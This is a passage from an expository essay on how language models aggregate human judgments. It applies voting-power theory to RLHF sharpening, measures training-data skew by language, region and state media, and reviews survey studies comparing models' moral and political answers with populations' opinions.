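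The theorem therefore does not show that a language model is an oligarchy. Every oligarchy is deductively closed and independent, so a model that breaks either condition on even one profile is not exactly an oligarchy. It could still behave like one on most of the questions people ask, but the theorem is not enough to determine whether it does.

### Weight and power

To see how close a weighted rule can come to oligarchy or dictatorship, suppose the population consists of three blocs, A, B and C, and everyone within a bloc agrees. The rule accepts a proposition if the blocs that accept it have enough combined weight, accepts its negation by the same standard, and otherwise accepts neither.

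If A, B and C have weights of 70, 25 and 5 and the threshold is a simple majority, A always gets its way. B and C together have 30 percent of the weight but no influence on the result. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) states that, in general, the largest voter is a dictator if its own weight reaches the threshold and the combined weight of the others does not.

With weights of 45, 35 and 20, any two blocs can outvote the third. A has more than twice the weight of C, but if they exchanged weights, the same combinations would win. The Banzhaf index measures a bloc's voting power by how often it is critical, meaning that a winning combination would lose without it. The index is the number of times the bloc is critical, divided by the total for all blocs. Here the winning combinations are the three pairs and all three blocs together. Both members of each pair are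 critical, but no bloc is critical when all three agree, because the other two would still win. Each bloc is therefore critical twice, out of a total of six, and has an index of one-third.

| Weights of A, B, C | Weight needed | Smallest winning combinations | Banzhaf index of A, B, C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 25, 5 | more than half | A | 1, 0, 0 | Dictatorship of A |
| 50, 30, 20 | more than half | A with B, A with C | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | A has a veto |
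| 45, 35, 20 | more than half | any two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Equal power |
| 45, 35, 20 | two-thirds | A with B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Oligarchy of A and B |

The last row has the same weights as the row above, but its higher threshold produces an oligarchy. A and B together have 80 percent of the weight, which is enough, while A and C have 65 percent and fall just short. The rule accepts exactly what A and B both accept, regardless of what C thinks. So whether unequal weights amount to oligarchy depends on the threshold as well as the weights.

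The threshold also affects consistency. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 45, 35 and 20 and hold the same judgments as Ana, Ben and Carla. Under a simple majority, the rule accepts each duty but denies that both hold, just as when the three people had one vote each. With a threshold of two-thirds, it accepts the duty to parents and leaves the rest undecided.

According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, the index is named after John Banzhaf, who used it in a 1965 law review article, "Weighted voting doesn't work", to show that the Nassau County Board of Supervisors in New York had an unfair voting system. In a calculation for the Scottish Parliament published by Moravian University, the Liberal Democrats have 14 more seats than the Greens, but both parties have an index of 11.1 percent.

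A bloc can also have much more power than its weight suggests. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) considers a voter with 20 percent of the weight and many small voters who share the rest equally. Suppose there are 100 small voters, each with 0.8 percent of the weight and each deciding by coin toss. Their votes then split evenly enough for the large voter to decide the outcome about 99 percent of the time. A modest but united group of writers could dominate a model's usual answer in the same way if the other writers' judgments were random.

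That calculation also shows the index's main weakness. The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, but real moral opinions are correlated. If 90 percent of the small voters held the same view for shared reasons, the large voter would be powerless.

Real groups are also rarely united. If opinion within A is divided, a weight of 70 percent no longer guarantees control. When 60 percent of A's text approves of an act, A contributes 42 percentage points of approval and 28 of rejection. If B and C both reject the act, rejection wins by 58 to 42, against the majority view in A. A's majority view is certain to win only if it makes up more than about 71 percent of A's text, since 0.71 × 70 is roughly 50.

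### How sharpening turns weight into control

After pretraining alone, a united bloc with 70 percent of the weight supplies only 70 percent of a perfectly fitted model's answers, because pretraining does not use a threshold. If a later step makes the more probable answer close to certain, the other blocs lose almost all of their share of the answers.

Post-training can do this. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse a population of raters who choose between two answers, of whom a fraction p prefer answer y. Fitting the reward model gives y a score that exceeds the other answer's by log(p/(1 − p)). The trained model's probability for y is then proportional to

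π_ref(y) × p^(1/β).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before this stage of training, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. (This β is the reciprocal of the β in Halpern and colleagues' formula, so a smaller value now means stronger training.) Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

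If the reference policy is neutral between the two answers and 80 percent of raters prefer y, the odds in favour of y are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1 the trained model's odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so it gives y 99.9999 percent of the time. Much smaller majorities grow too:

| Raters who prefer y | Model's rate at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
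| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

These figures assume that training reaches the optimal solution, which it may not in practice. They also describe only the annotators' influence. The people who wrote the pretraining text influence the model through π_ref, and the formula does not raise their share to any power. In the earlier example, the starting model gave answer B only 20 percent of the time, although 70 percent of annotators preferred it. With β at 0.1, B would rise to about 99.9 percent, so the annotators would almost completely override the writers.

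Sampling can also widen the gaps between writers' shares of the weight. Developers and users can set a temperature t, which raises each probability to the power 1/t before the program rescales them. If one of two possible one-word verdicts has a probability of 70 percent, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to about 84 percent and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 99.98 percent. As t approaches zero, the model gives only its most probable answer, so a united bloc with 70 percent of the weight becomes a dictator that determines every verdict.

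Sharpening does not violate anonymity by itself. The formula contains p, the share of raters who prefer an answer, but nothing about who they are. If all raters supply equally many labels, exchanging their opinions changes neither p nor the trained model. As β approaches zero with a neutral reference policy, the result is majority rule, which is anonymous. The inequality has to come from another source, such as one bloc supplying 70 percent of the labels. Sharpening then turns any weight above one-half into nearly complete control. If blocs A, B and C have weights of 45, 35 and 20 percent, none of them gains that control alone. When B and C agree against A, they have 55 percent of the weight, and at β = 0.1 the model gives their preferred answer about 88 percent of the time.

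Slocum and colleagues trace the sharpening to the penalty, which has two parts. The first, the cross-entropy, discourages answers that the reference policy finds improbable. The second, the entropy, rewards variety. In the standard method both have the same strength, β. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own strength, α, and the probability of y becomes proportional to

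π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

With α = β, this is the standard method. With α = 1 and a neutral reference policy, the model gives an answer with 80 percent support 80 percent of the time. Values of α between β and 1 give results between these two. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.4, for example, the model would give that answer about 97 percent of the time.

When α is larger than β, the formula also reduces the influence of the people who wrote the pretraining text, because the exponent on the reference policy falls below one. If the reference policy favoured the other answer by 4 to 1, a model with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would still give y about 78 percent of the time. The raters would be represented roughly proportionally, but the writers would have very little influence.

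To test the trade-off between variety and quality, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public set of preference data with different values of α. They measured variety by comparing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and quality with a chatbot benchmark and a separate reward model, among other methods. More entropy gave more varied answers, but beyond some point quality fell. Raising the sampling temperature instead made quality fall faster and soon produced strings that weren't words. Their approach worked best at settings between the standard method and full proportionality.

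They suggest that noise may explain part of the loss. Raters disagree about 37 percent of the time in this data set, and much of that may be random error, which following the majority would remove. The same reasoning is riskier for moral questions. Sharpening is useful if the 20 percent misread the question, but it removes a real minority view from the answers if they understood the question and disagreed.

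Researchers also disagree about whether a model should sometimes answer as a minority would, in order to represent that minority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a rule called maximal lotteries, which always picks an answer that beats every other answer in head-to-head majority votes, and randomises only if no such answer exists. They consider it a flaw when a model fails to return the majority's choice, whereas Slocum and colleagues object when it returns that choice nearly every time. Under maximal lotteries, a united bloc that supplied most of the labels would, by design, decide the answer.

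### What an actual oligarchy would look like

Even a strongly sharpened model differs from an oligarchy in one observable way. A majority rule almost always has an answer, while an oligarchy is silent whenever its members disagree. If A and B are the dominant groups, an oligarchy of A and B should give firm verdicts where they agree, even if everyone else thinks the opposite, and no verdict where they differ. With weights of 45, 35 and 20, four kinds of rule make these predictions:

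| Who approves | Oligarchy of A and B | Weighted majority | Unanimity rule | Unsharpened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, not C | Approves | Approves | Silent | Approves 80% of the time |
| Only A | Silent | Disapproves | Silent | Approves 45% of the time |
| Only B | Silent | Disapproves | Silent | Approves 35% of the time |
| All three | Approves | Approves | Approves | Always approves |

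Only an oligarchy of A and B gives firm verdicts when they agree and no verdict when they differ. The test needs both conditions because a weighted majority also gives firm verdicts when A and B agree, and a unanimity rule also gives none when they differ.

Silence here means giving no verdict, so a model that approves in one conversation and disapproves in the next is not silent. List and colleagues discuss a counterpart to the unanimity rule. This counterpart accepts any claim that at least one perspective accepts, so it can accept both a claim and its negation. When we pool an alternating model's answers over many conversations, the model looks more like this rule than the unanimity rule.

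No published study seems to have run this test. It would need the opinions of the groups that wrote most of the training text, the opinions of everyone else, and a model's judgments on the same questions. Some existing results are relevant to part of the question.

In one example from *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude for its stance on abortion. It replied that it aimed to remain neutral because reasonable people disagree, and offered factual information instead. This response is consistent with an oligarchy whose members are divided on abortion, but it is equally consistent with a unanimity rule or an instruction from the developer to avoid taking sides.

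The wider evidence on contested issues points away from oligarchy. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on questions such as whether the US penny should stay in circulation. Most rarely refused to pick a side. The exception was Claude Opus 4, and the researchers suspect that its developer deliberately trained it to refuse questions about its political views. This difference suggests that refusals depend more on developers' decisions than on divisions among the dominant writers, because such divisions should lead models trained on broadly similar text to refuse similar questions. All the models leaned towards the "pro" side across the issues, so the way the researchers posed the questions may also have influenced the answers.

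To meet the other half of the test, a model must give firm verdicts where the dominant groups agree. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models with an online advice community. All four models assigned 891 posts to a harm-related category, and the researchers take the community to have read these posts the same way. Yet the models used nine times as much hedging language as the community and 28 times as much therapeutic framing, which suggests that their verdicts were not firm. However, the study measured how models give advice, and a model can firmly judge that someone behaved badly but still hedge about whether the other person should leave. Agreement among four models also does not show that the groups who wrote most of their training text agree.

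Finished chatbots are poor subjects for this test because developers' policies on neutrality and caution can make them hedge or stay silent whatever the writers of the training data think. A better test would ask the same model, before and after post-training, about moral questions those policies don't cover, such as whether to report a friend's minor theft. Researchers could then check whether the model withholds judgment specifically where the largest groups of writers disagree, or sides with the largest group.

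## Counting who wrote the training text

Testing for oligarchy in this way would require knowing which groups wrote most of the training text, and nobody has a list of the authors. But researchers can count web pages by language, by the ending of their address and, in some cases, by publisher. These counts show several large inequalities, mostly between languages and regions, but they show much less about individual people.

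### Languages

The most useful public counts come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Many open training sets start from its archive, which contains roughly 50 billion pages according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), a description of a data set for Indian languages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of these pages with its share of the world's speakers. For rarer languages, Keenable's machine-generated report *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists page shares from the August 2026 crawl.

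A simple measure of skew is a language's share of pages divided by its share of speakers. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of world's people who speak it | Ratio | Source of page share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 | Wilson and colleagues, 2026 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 | Wilson and colleagues, 2026 |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 7.3% | 0.03 | *Chitrakshara*, 2026 |
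| Gujarati | 0.0127% | 0.8% | 0.016 | Keenable, August 2026 crawl |
| Amharic | 0.0046% | 0.4% | 0.011 | Keenable, August 2026 crawl |

The speaker shares for English and Arabic come from Wilson and colleagues. The other shares are speaker counts divided by a world population of 8.3 billion. The Hindi count, 609 million, is the 2025 figure from Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages. The counts for Gujarati (65.5 million) and Amharic (35 million) come from Keenable.

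Per speaker, English has about 200 times as many pages as Amharic. The exact ratios depend on who counts as a speaker. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, which plots speakers against amounts of text, warns that some sources count only native speakers while others include second-language speakers. Counting only the roughly 390 million native speakers of English would give it a ratio of about 9. The figures in the Gujarati and Amharic rows already count only native speakers, and adding second-language speakers would lower their ratios further.

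Keenable also estimates that 1.7 billion people natively speak languages that each make up less than 0.1 percent of the pages. The estimate is rough because the report gives speaker counts for only 7 of the 122 language codes involved.

Part of the skew may come from how the web is crawled rather than from the web itself. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. Figures for how much of the web is in English also differ. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English as the language of 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026. But OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which relies partly on estimates, puts English at 20 percent of web pages, Chinese at 19 percent and Hindi at 3.8 percent.

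These figures measure different things, since a site whose main language is English may also have pages in other languages. If OBDILCI is right, English has about as many web pages as its number of speakers would suggest, and Hindi pages are 19 times as common on the web as in Common Crawl. People wrote those missing pages, but a model trained on the crawl does not learn from them.

### From the crawl to the training set

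A page count also only approximates share of text, because pages differ in length and developers don't use all of them. FineWeb, a large open training set drawn from Common Crawl, gives a count closer to what a model processes. Its English part covers crawls up to mid-2025 and has 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which EleutherAI converts to about 11.5 trillion words. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb-2, the companion set for other languages, has just over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script.

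If a developer simply combined the two, English would make up nearly 80 percent of the words, which is almost twice its share of pages in the crawl and more than four times its share of speakers. The comparison is approximate because FineWeb-2 stops a year earlier and the English word count is an estimate.

Developers can choose a different mix. The Swiss universities that released the open model Apertus in September 2025 reported that about 40 percent of its training text was in languages other than English. The data sets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, are perhaps more typical. Wilson and colleagues found in December 2025 that English-only data sets made up 57 percent of the site's language-labeled text by volume, and multilingual sets that include English made up another 30 percent. Only about a tenth of the site's data sets had a language label.

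Some training text has no human author. Wilson and colleagues note that developers trained the model Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, and that other AI models had generated or curated around 40 percent of them. Machine text also reaches training sets through the web. In *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI generated roughly 30 percent of the internet by 2025. They worry most about languages with little text, where generated pages can more easily outnumber those written by people. For such a language, even the low ratios in the table could overstate how much its speakers wrote.

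### Regions and people offline

Common Crawl also sorts pages by the ending of the web address. In its crawls of early 2026, European endings such as .de and .fr made up 29.7 percent of pages, Asian endings 8.9 percent and African endings 0.6 percent. Europe has about 9 percent of the world's people, Asia nearly 60 percent and Africa about 19 percent.

The regional figures leave out more than half of the pages. Addresses ending in .com or .net, which people anywhere can register, account for 45 percent of pages, and .org and other endings not assigned to a region account for another 8.5 percent. Even if none of these pages came from Europe, its share of all pages would be more than three times its share of the world's population. For Africa to reach its population share, Africans would have to have produced about a third of the unplaced pages, but African endings make up little more than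 1 percent of the pages with a regional ending. Some country endings are misleading, such as Tuvalu's .tv, which is popular with video sites around the world, but such errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

In 2013, .com and .net together had 76 percent of pages, European endings 6.0 percent, Asian endings 0.85 percent and African endings 0.19 percent. All three continents' shares have grown since then. European endings had about 7 times as many pages as Asian ones in 2013 and now have about 3 times as many, but they went from having about 31 times as many pages as African endings to about 49 times as many. Some of that change may reflect which pages Common Crawl chose to visit.

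Many people could not have written web text. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82 percent of people in cities are online, compared with 63 percent in rural areas. Someone who is offline may still appear in a digitised book or an interview, but most offline people probably have zero weight.

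Not everyone who is online writes, either. ITU reports that 79 percent of men and 74 percent of women use the internet. If all internet users wrote the same amount, women would write about 48 percent of the text, but on Wikipedia, at least, they have written far less.

### A few writers within each language

Wikipedia matters more than its size suggests, because developers often include it in training sets and also use it as a model of good writing when they filter other pages. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) re-examined a 2008 survey in which 12.7 percent of editors were women. Correcting for who tends to answer such surveys raised the estimate to 16.1 percent. The share may have changed since 2008, but the survey shows that a group with nearly equal access can still be a small minority of editors.

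Even among people who use the same site, a few do most of the writing. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that the most active tenth of U.S. adults on Twitter wrote 80 percent of all tweets by U.S. adults. On average, a user in that tenth wrote 36 times as many tweets as a user outside it. Blogs and forums could well have the same pattern, though these figures don't measure anyone's share of a training set, since tweets may be a small part of it.

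Li, Haider and colleagues measured concentration in the training text itself. They took a database of state media, meaning outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, and searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from those outlets' web addresses. They kept 118 million articles from 136 countries. In some languages the outlets of one or a few states supplied a large part of everything:

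| Language | Pages from state media | Part of these from outlets under editorial control |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The last column separates outlets whose government controls what they publish from independent public broadcasters. State media supplied only 1.0 percent of pages in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese, because both languages have so much other text.

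For a user who writes in Uyghur, these shares may matter more than the language's tiny share of the whole training set. A prompt in Uyghur shifts weight towards the people who wrote the Uyghur text, and nearly a fifth of the Uyghur pages came from a small number of newsrooms. Journalists there may also be writing what an editor or a ministry wants, and then their pages are weak evidence of their own judgment.

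Repetition adds to this. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the training set several times. Li, Haider and colleagues found that removing all the repeats would leave 58 million of the 118 million articles, which means each article appears about twice on average.

### What developers and publishers leave out

Raw web text contains much spam and many broken pages, so developers filter it. A common quality filter is a small classifier, a program that learns to tell two sets of examples apart. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a typical version, trained on 50,000 documents considered high-quality and 50,000 random web documents treated as low-quality. The classifier scores each new page by how closely it resembles the high-quality examples, and the developer discards pages below a chosen score. Other filters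 measure how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page's text, or use a language model to rate the page's quality.

However much text a filter discards, it changes the groups' shares only if it keeps a larger fraction of some groups' text than of others'. In the earlier example, groups A, B and C wrote 70, 25 and 5 percent of the text. If a filter kept half of A's text but only a fifth of B's and C's, the shares would become about 85, 12 and 2 percent, and a perfectly fitted model's approval of the disputed act would rise from 67 to 74 percent.

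Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, looked for such differences in a copy of the filter used to select training text for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. To compare similar texts by writers from known places, they gathered articles from high school newspapers across the United States and linked each school to data on its area. The filter tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as factual reliability or literary prizes.

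Lucy and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters on a much wider range of people. They collected 10.3 million web pages where site creators describe themselves, and extracted what these people did, what interested them and where they were from. Some quality filters in effect selected by topic, and filters meant to keep only English missed English from some parts of the world. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work in concluding that quality filters often systematically exclude whole communities as well as topics.

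Neither study's findings depend on developers having intended to favour anyone. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular on Reddit gives high scores to text that resembles what people write there. People who already wrote a lot on those sites therefore benefit both from their own text and from the standard it sets for everyone else's.

Later work extended these findings to dialect and newer filters. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined how 16 filters, including some that use a language model to judge quality, affect text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Most were more likely to keep text in the mainstream English of white Americans. Filters for harmful content can have a similar side effect, but quality filters do not replace them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that most toxic content passed through quality filters.

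Some of this research studies the people a text mentions rather than the people who wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), for example, sorts 102,727 English web documents by the gender and origin of the people who appear in them, then compares how four filters affect each group. This is useful for studying how models portray a group, but it is weaker evidence about whose judgments the models learn, because a page about Nigerian women may have been written by a British man.

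Publishers also remove text by telling crawlers to stay away from their sites. Among English pages from state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to opt-outs. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, but the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent with the 2022 ratings. All state media together made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, so this change alone barely affects the overall mix. Opt-outs would matter more if careful publishers outside state media were also the most likely to opt out, which seems plausible but can't be tested with these data.

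### How far the counts reach

The language table does not show which countries the writers come from. Many Indians write in English, so the ratio of 0.03 for Hindi understates how much Hindi speakers contribute to the training text. Some of the English text also comes from Russian and Chinese state media. Russian outlets have 8.3 million English pages in the data, compared with 6.2 million in all other languages combined, and Chinese outlets have 2.4 million English pages, compared with about 420,000 in other languages. A large English share therefore does not necessarily mean a large American or British share, and nobody knows how to divide the English text by country.

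Counting authors by age, gender, class or religion is harder still, because most web pages don't identify their authors. The studies of school newspapers and self-descriptions avoided this problem by using unusual texts that could be linked to their authors' social groups. They show which groups' writing a filter favors within those texts, but not what share of a complete training set any group wrote.

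Most text is also irrelevant to moral questions. Product descriptions and football results increase a group's share of the text but add little to its weight on a question about family duties. If group C in the example wrote about such duties four times as often per page as A and B, its share of the relevant text would be 17 percent instead of 5. No published count seems to break down a training set's moral passages by group of writers, so the weights that matter most for moral verdicts are still guesses, even for fully open models.

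These figures cover only public data. The leading laboratories publish little about what they train on, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls the origins of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque". The laboratories' models may learn from licensed books, private collections or large amounts of AI-generated text that no outsider has counted.

Estimates of any country's, gender's or class's share of the text are mostly guesswork, but a model can fail the permutation test whatever the exact figures are. Several inequalities in public web data are well established. English has far more text than its number of speakers would suggest, Africa has far less than its population would suggest, and a quarter of the world's people are offline. Some filters also favour certain writers, at least on the texts that researchers tested.

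We can infer fairly safely that commercial models' training text is skewed towards English. A developer who started from Common Crawl would have to discard about 69 percent of the English pages, and keep every page in every other language, to bring English down to its share of speakers.

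## Whose opinions models give when surveyed

If the share of training text in each language determined a model's moral answers, those answers should resemble the opinions of English speakers more than those of Hindi or Amharic speakers. Researchers test this by asking models questions that pollsters have already asked thousands of people.

Such a survey can measure a model's default answers or its simulation accuracy, meaning how closely it matches a group's real answers when told to answer as that group. A model might simulate Jordanians' answers accurately but never answer as most Jordanians would unless asked to. High simulation accuracy therefore does not show that a group's judgments have much weight in the model's default answers.

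### American groups

Much later work follows the method of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, on topics from abortion to automation, and recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

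Most of the questions have ordered options, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With N options, the similarity score for a question is 1 − distance/(N − 1), so a perfect match scores 1.

Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose the first, second, third and fourth options on a scale. A model that always picks the first option matches the group's most common answer. But the group's answers are on average one step away from that option, out of a possible three, so the model scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The score depends on how varied a model's answers are as well as which way they lean.

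Two OpenAI models show what changed with post-training. The first, davinci, had only been through pretraining, while text-davinci-003 had also learned from human feedback.

| Group | Similarity to davinci | Similarity to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

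The pretrained model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes. The later model was closer to liberals and people on high incomes, and OpenAI's other feedback-trained models also leaned towards well-educated people. These groups resemble the annotators OpenAI had described for an earlier research project. Many of those annotators were young and had degrees, and almost none were 65 or over, an age group whose opinions every model matched poorly. However, OpenAI had not published who annotated data for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the pretrained ones, so this kind of training does not always produce the same shift.

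Every group's score in the table fell, including the liberals'. Sharpening probably explains much of the drop, because text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99 percent. For example, it put Joe Biden's approval at over 99 percent, which no large group of real Democrats would match. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

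The lean also varied by topic. On religion, even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. A single set of weights for all questions would therefore describe these models badly.

### Default answers across countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and politics in many countries. The default answers of the one Anthropic model they tested were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

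This is roughly what we would expect from a skew towards English, although the South American countries fit less well. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and most of its human feedback came from North Americans. The researchers also varied the amount of training on human feedback and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. That differs from the shift among American groups, perhaps because feedback can change which Americans a model resembles without much changing how closely it resembles people in other countries. The two companies may also have trained their models differently.

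In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026), Jeripity Venkata asked three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for advice on ten dilemmas, including ones about arranged marriage, care for ageing parents and disagreement with a manager. The prompts represented users from ten countries, sometimes by naming the country and sometimes only by using its language. Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with World Values Survey data.

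On average, the advice scored 0.76 points higher than the survey data for the same country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43, which the audit attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan as a group-oriented society.

The contrast between Nigeria and Japan comes almost entirely from the survey benchmarks. The models' advice scored about 3.9 on average for Nigeria and 3.7 for Japan, while the audit's survey benchmarks averaged about 2.1 and 4.1. Those benchmarks are doubtful. The audit gives Japan a 5.00 on the survey items for four of the ten dilemmas and describes this as the top of the response scale. A national average can be that high only if every respondent gives the highest answer, so the figures more likely reflect a country's position relative to other countries. With Japan at 5.00, the models' advice could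 not have scored above the benchmark on those four dilemmas.

Some survey items also seem to be mislabelled. For instance, the item the audit uses for attitudes to divorce appears to be the survey's question about respect for authority. The sizes of the gaps are therefore weak evidence, even though the statistical tests are highly significant.

The advice scores do not depend on the benchmarks. They averaged 3.94 when the prompt was in the user's language and named no country, and about 3.7 when it named one. Advice for Indian users was close to the midpoint of 3, but for every other country it was clearly on the individualist side. However, several of the imagined users already want the individualist option, so a model that tends to side with the user would also look individualist. One user, under pressure to leave her job after marrying, writes that she does not want to give up her career.

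In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model reword the dilemmas to make them harder to recognise. For each dilemma, they then compared the share of Reddit users who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The two shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and by 22 for a pool of answers from several models.

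The models did well where people largely agreed and badly where they didn't. On the most divisive dilemmas, the OpenAI models were off by about 34 points. Sharpening alone would produce this pattern, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points when 95 percent of people agreed, but by 45 points when 55 percent did. So the result does not show that the models favour some other group of people.

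Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons that Reddit users and models gave into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 percent for the users' ten most common. Autonomy came first on both lists, but it accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and only 5.5 percent of the users'. Developers train models extensively on text from Reddit, but a large weight for Reddit's writers cannot by itself explain that difference. Sharpening could explain it by making the most common reason even more common.

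### Knowing a view without giving it weight

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguished a model's default answers from its ability to speak for a particular view. They trained models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two options, such as a collectivist and an individualist one. The models' default answers moved to that side early in training. At first the models could usually still argue for the other side or choose its option when told to, but further training weakened this ability too.

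Most failures happened because a model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. When the researchers trained it only to identify the matching option, it regained much of its ability to answer from either side's view. Its default answers mostly stayed the same, so getting better at identifying a view did not lead the model to give that view much more weight.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on unequal simulation accuracy. The researchers tested nine open models on 160 World Values Survey questions that people in all 59 countries studied had answered. They divided each country's respondents by two of four characteristics (gender, age, education and income), which gave 2,420 subpopulations with more than ten respondents each, such as American women aged 18 to 24. They then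 told each model to answer as a member of each subpopulation.

The accuracy for a question is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the real one. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Averaging over questions and subpopulations gives each country an accuracy A_c. The equality index is then

Eq = σ/μ,

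where μ is the mean of the 59 countries' accuracies and σ is their standard deviation. Despite its name, a lower index means more equal accuracy.

Average accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739, and the index ranged from 0.0286 to 0.0546. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, had an index of 0.0486, which means its accuracy for a country typically differed from its average of 0.739 by about 0.036. ChatGLM3-6B was the most equal across countries but less accurate on average. The index needs to be read alongside average accuracy, because a model that simulated every country equally badly would have a perfect index of zero.

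Models simulated people in Australia, North America and Europe more accurately than people in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income per person, internet use, innovation score and quality of government. It also tended to be higher for countries that other researchers classify as more individualist. Jian and colleagues found similar inequalities with a second international survey.

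These are correlations, and wealth, internet use and individualism tend to go together. The correlations fit the idea that people who write more online are easier to simulate, but Jian and colleagues did not measure how much text came from each country. Most of the nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may have smaller gaps.

The researchers found that when GLM-4-9B simulated Iraqis, its answers were closer to real American answers than to real Iraqi ones on more than half of the questions. For example, over 95 percent of Iraqis and about 60 percent of Americans say they trust their family completely. In the model's simulated answers, the figure was around 40 percent for both countries. That is closer to the American figure but too low for either country, so the error involves more than replacing Iraqi opinion with American opinion.

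Jian and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the simulations. Asking questions in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually raised accuracy for countries where people speak those languages. When Qwen2.5-72B answered for Jordanians in English, it always put freedom before security, although 90 percent of Jordanians choose security. In Arabic, it chose security 79 percent of the time. But these prompts made accuracy across 27 countries more equal, or left it about as equal, in only four of eight models. In the other four, the gains went mainly to certain language groups, so accuracy remained unequal but in a different pattern.

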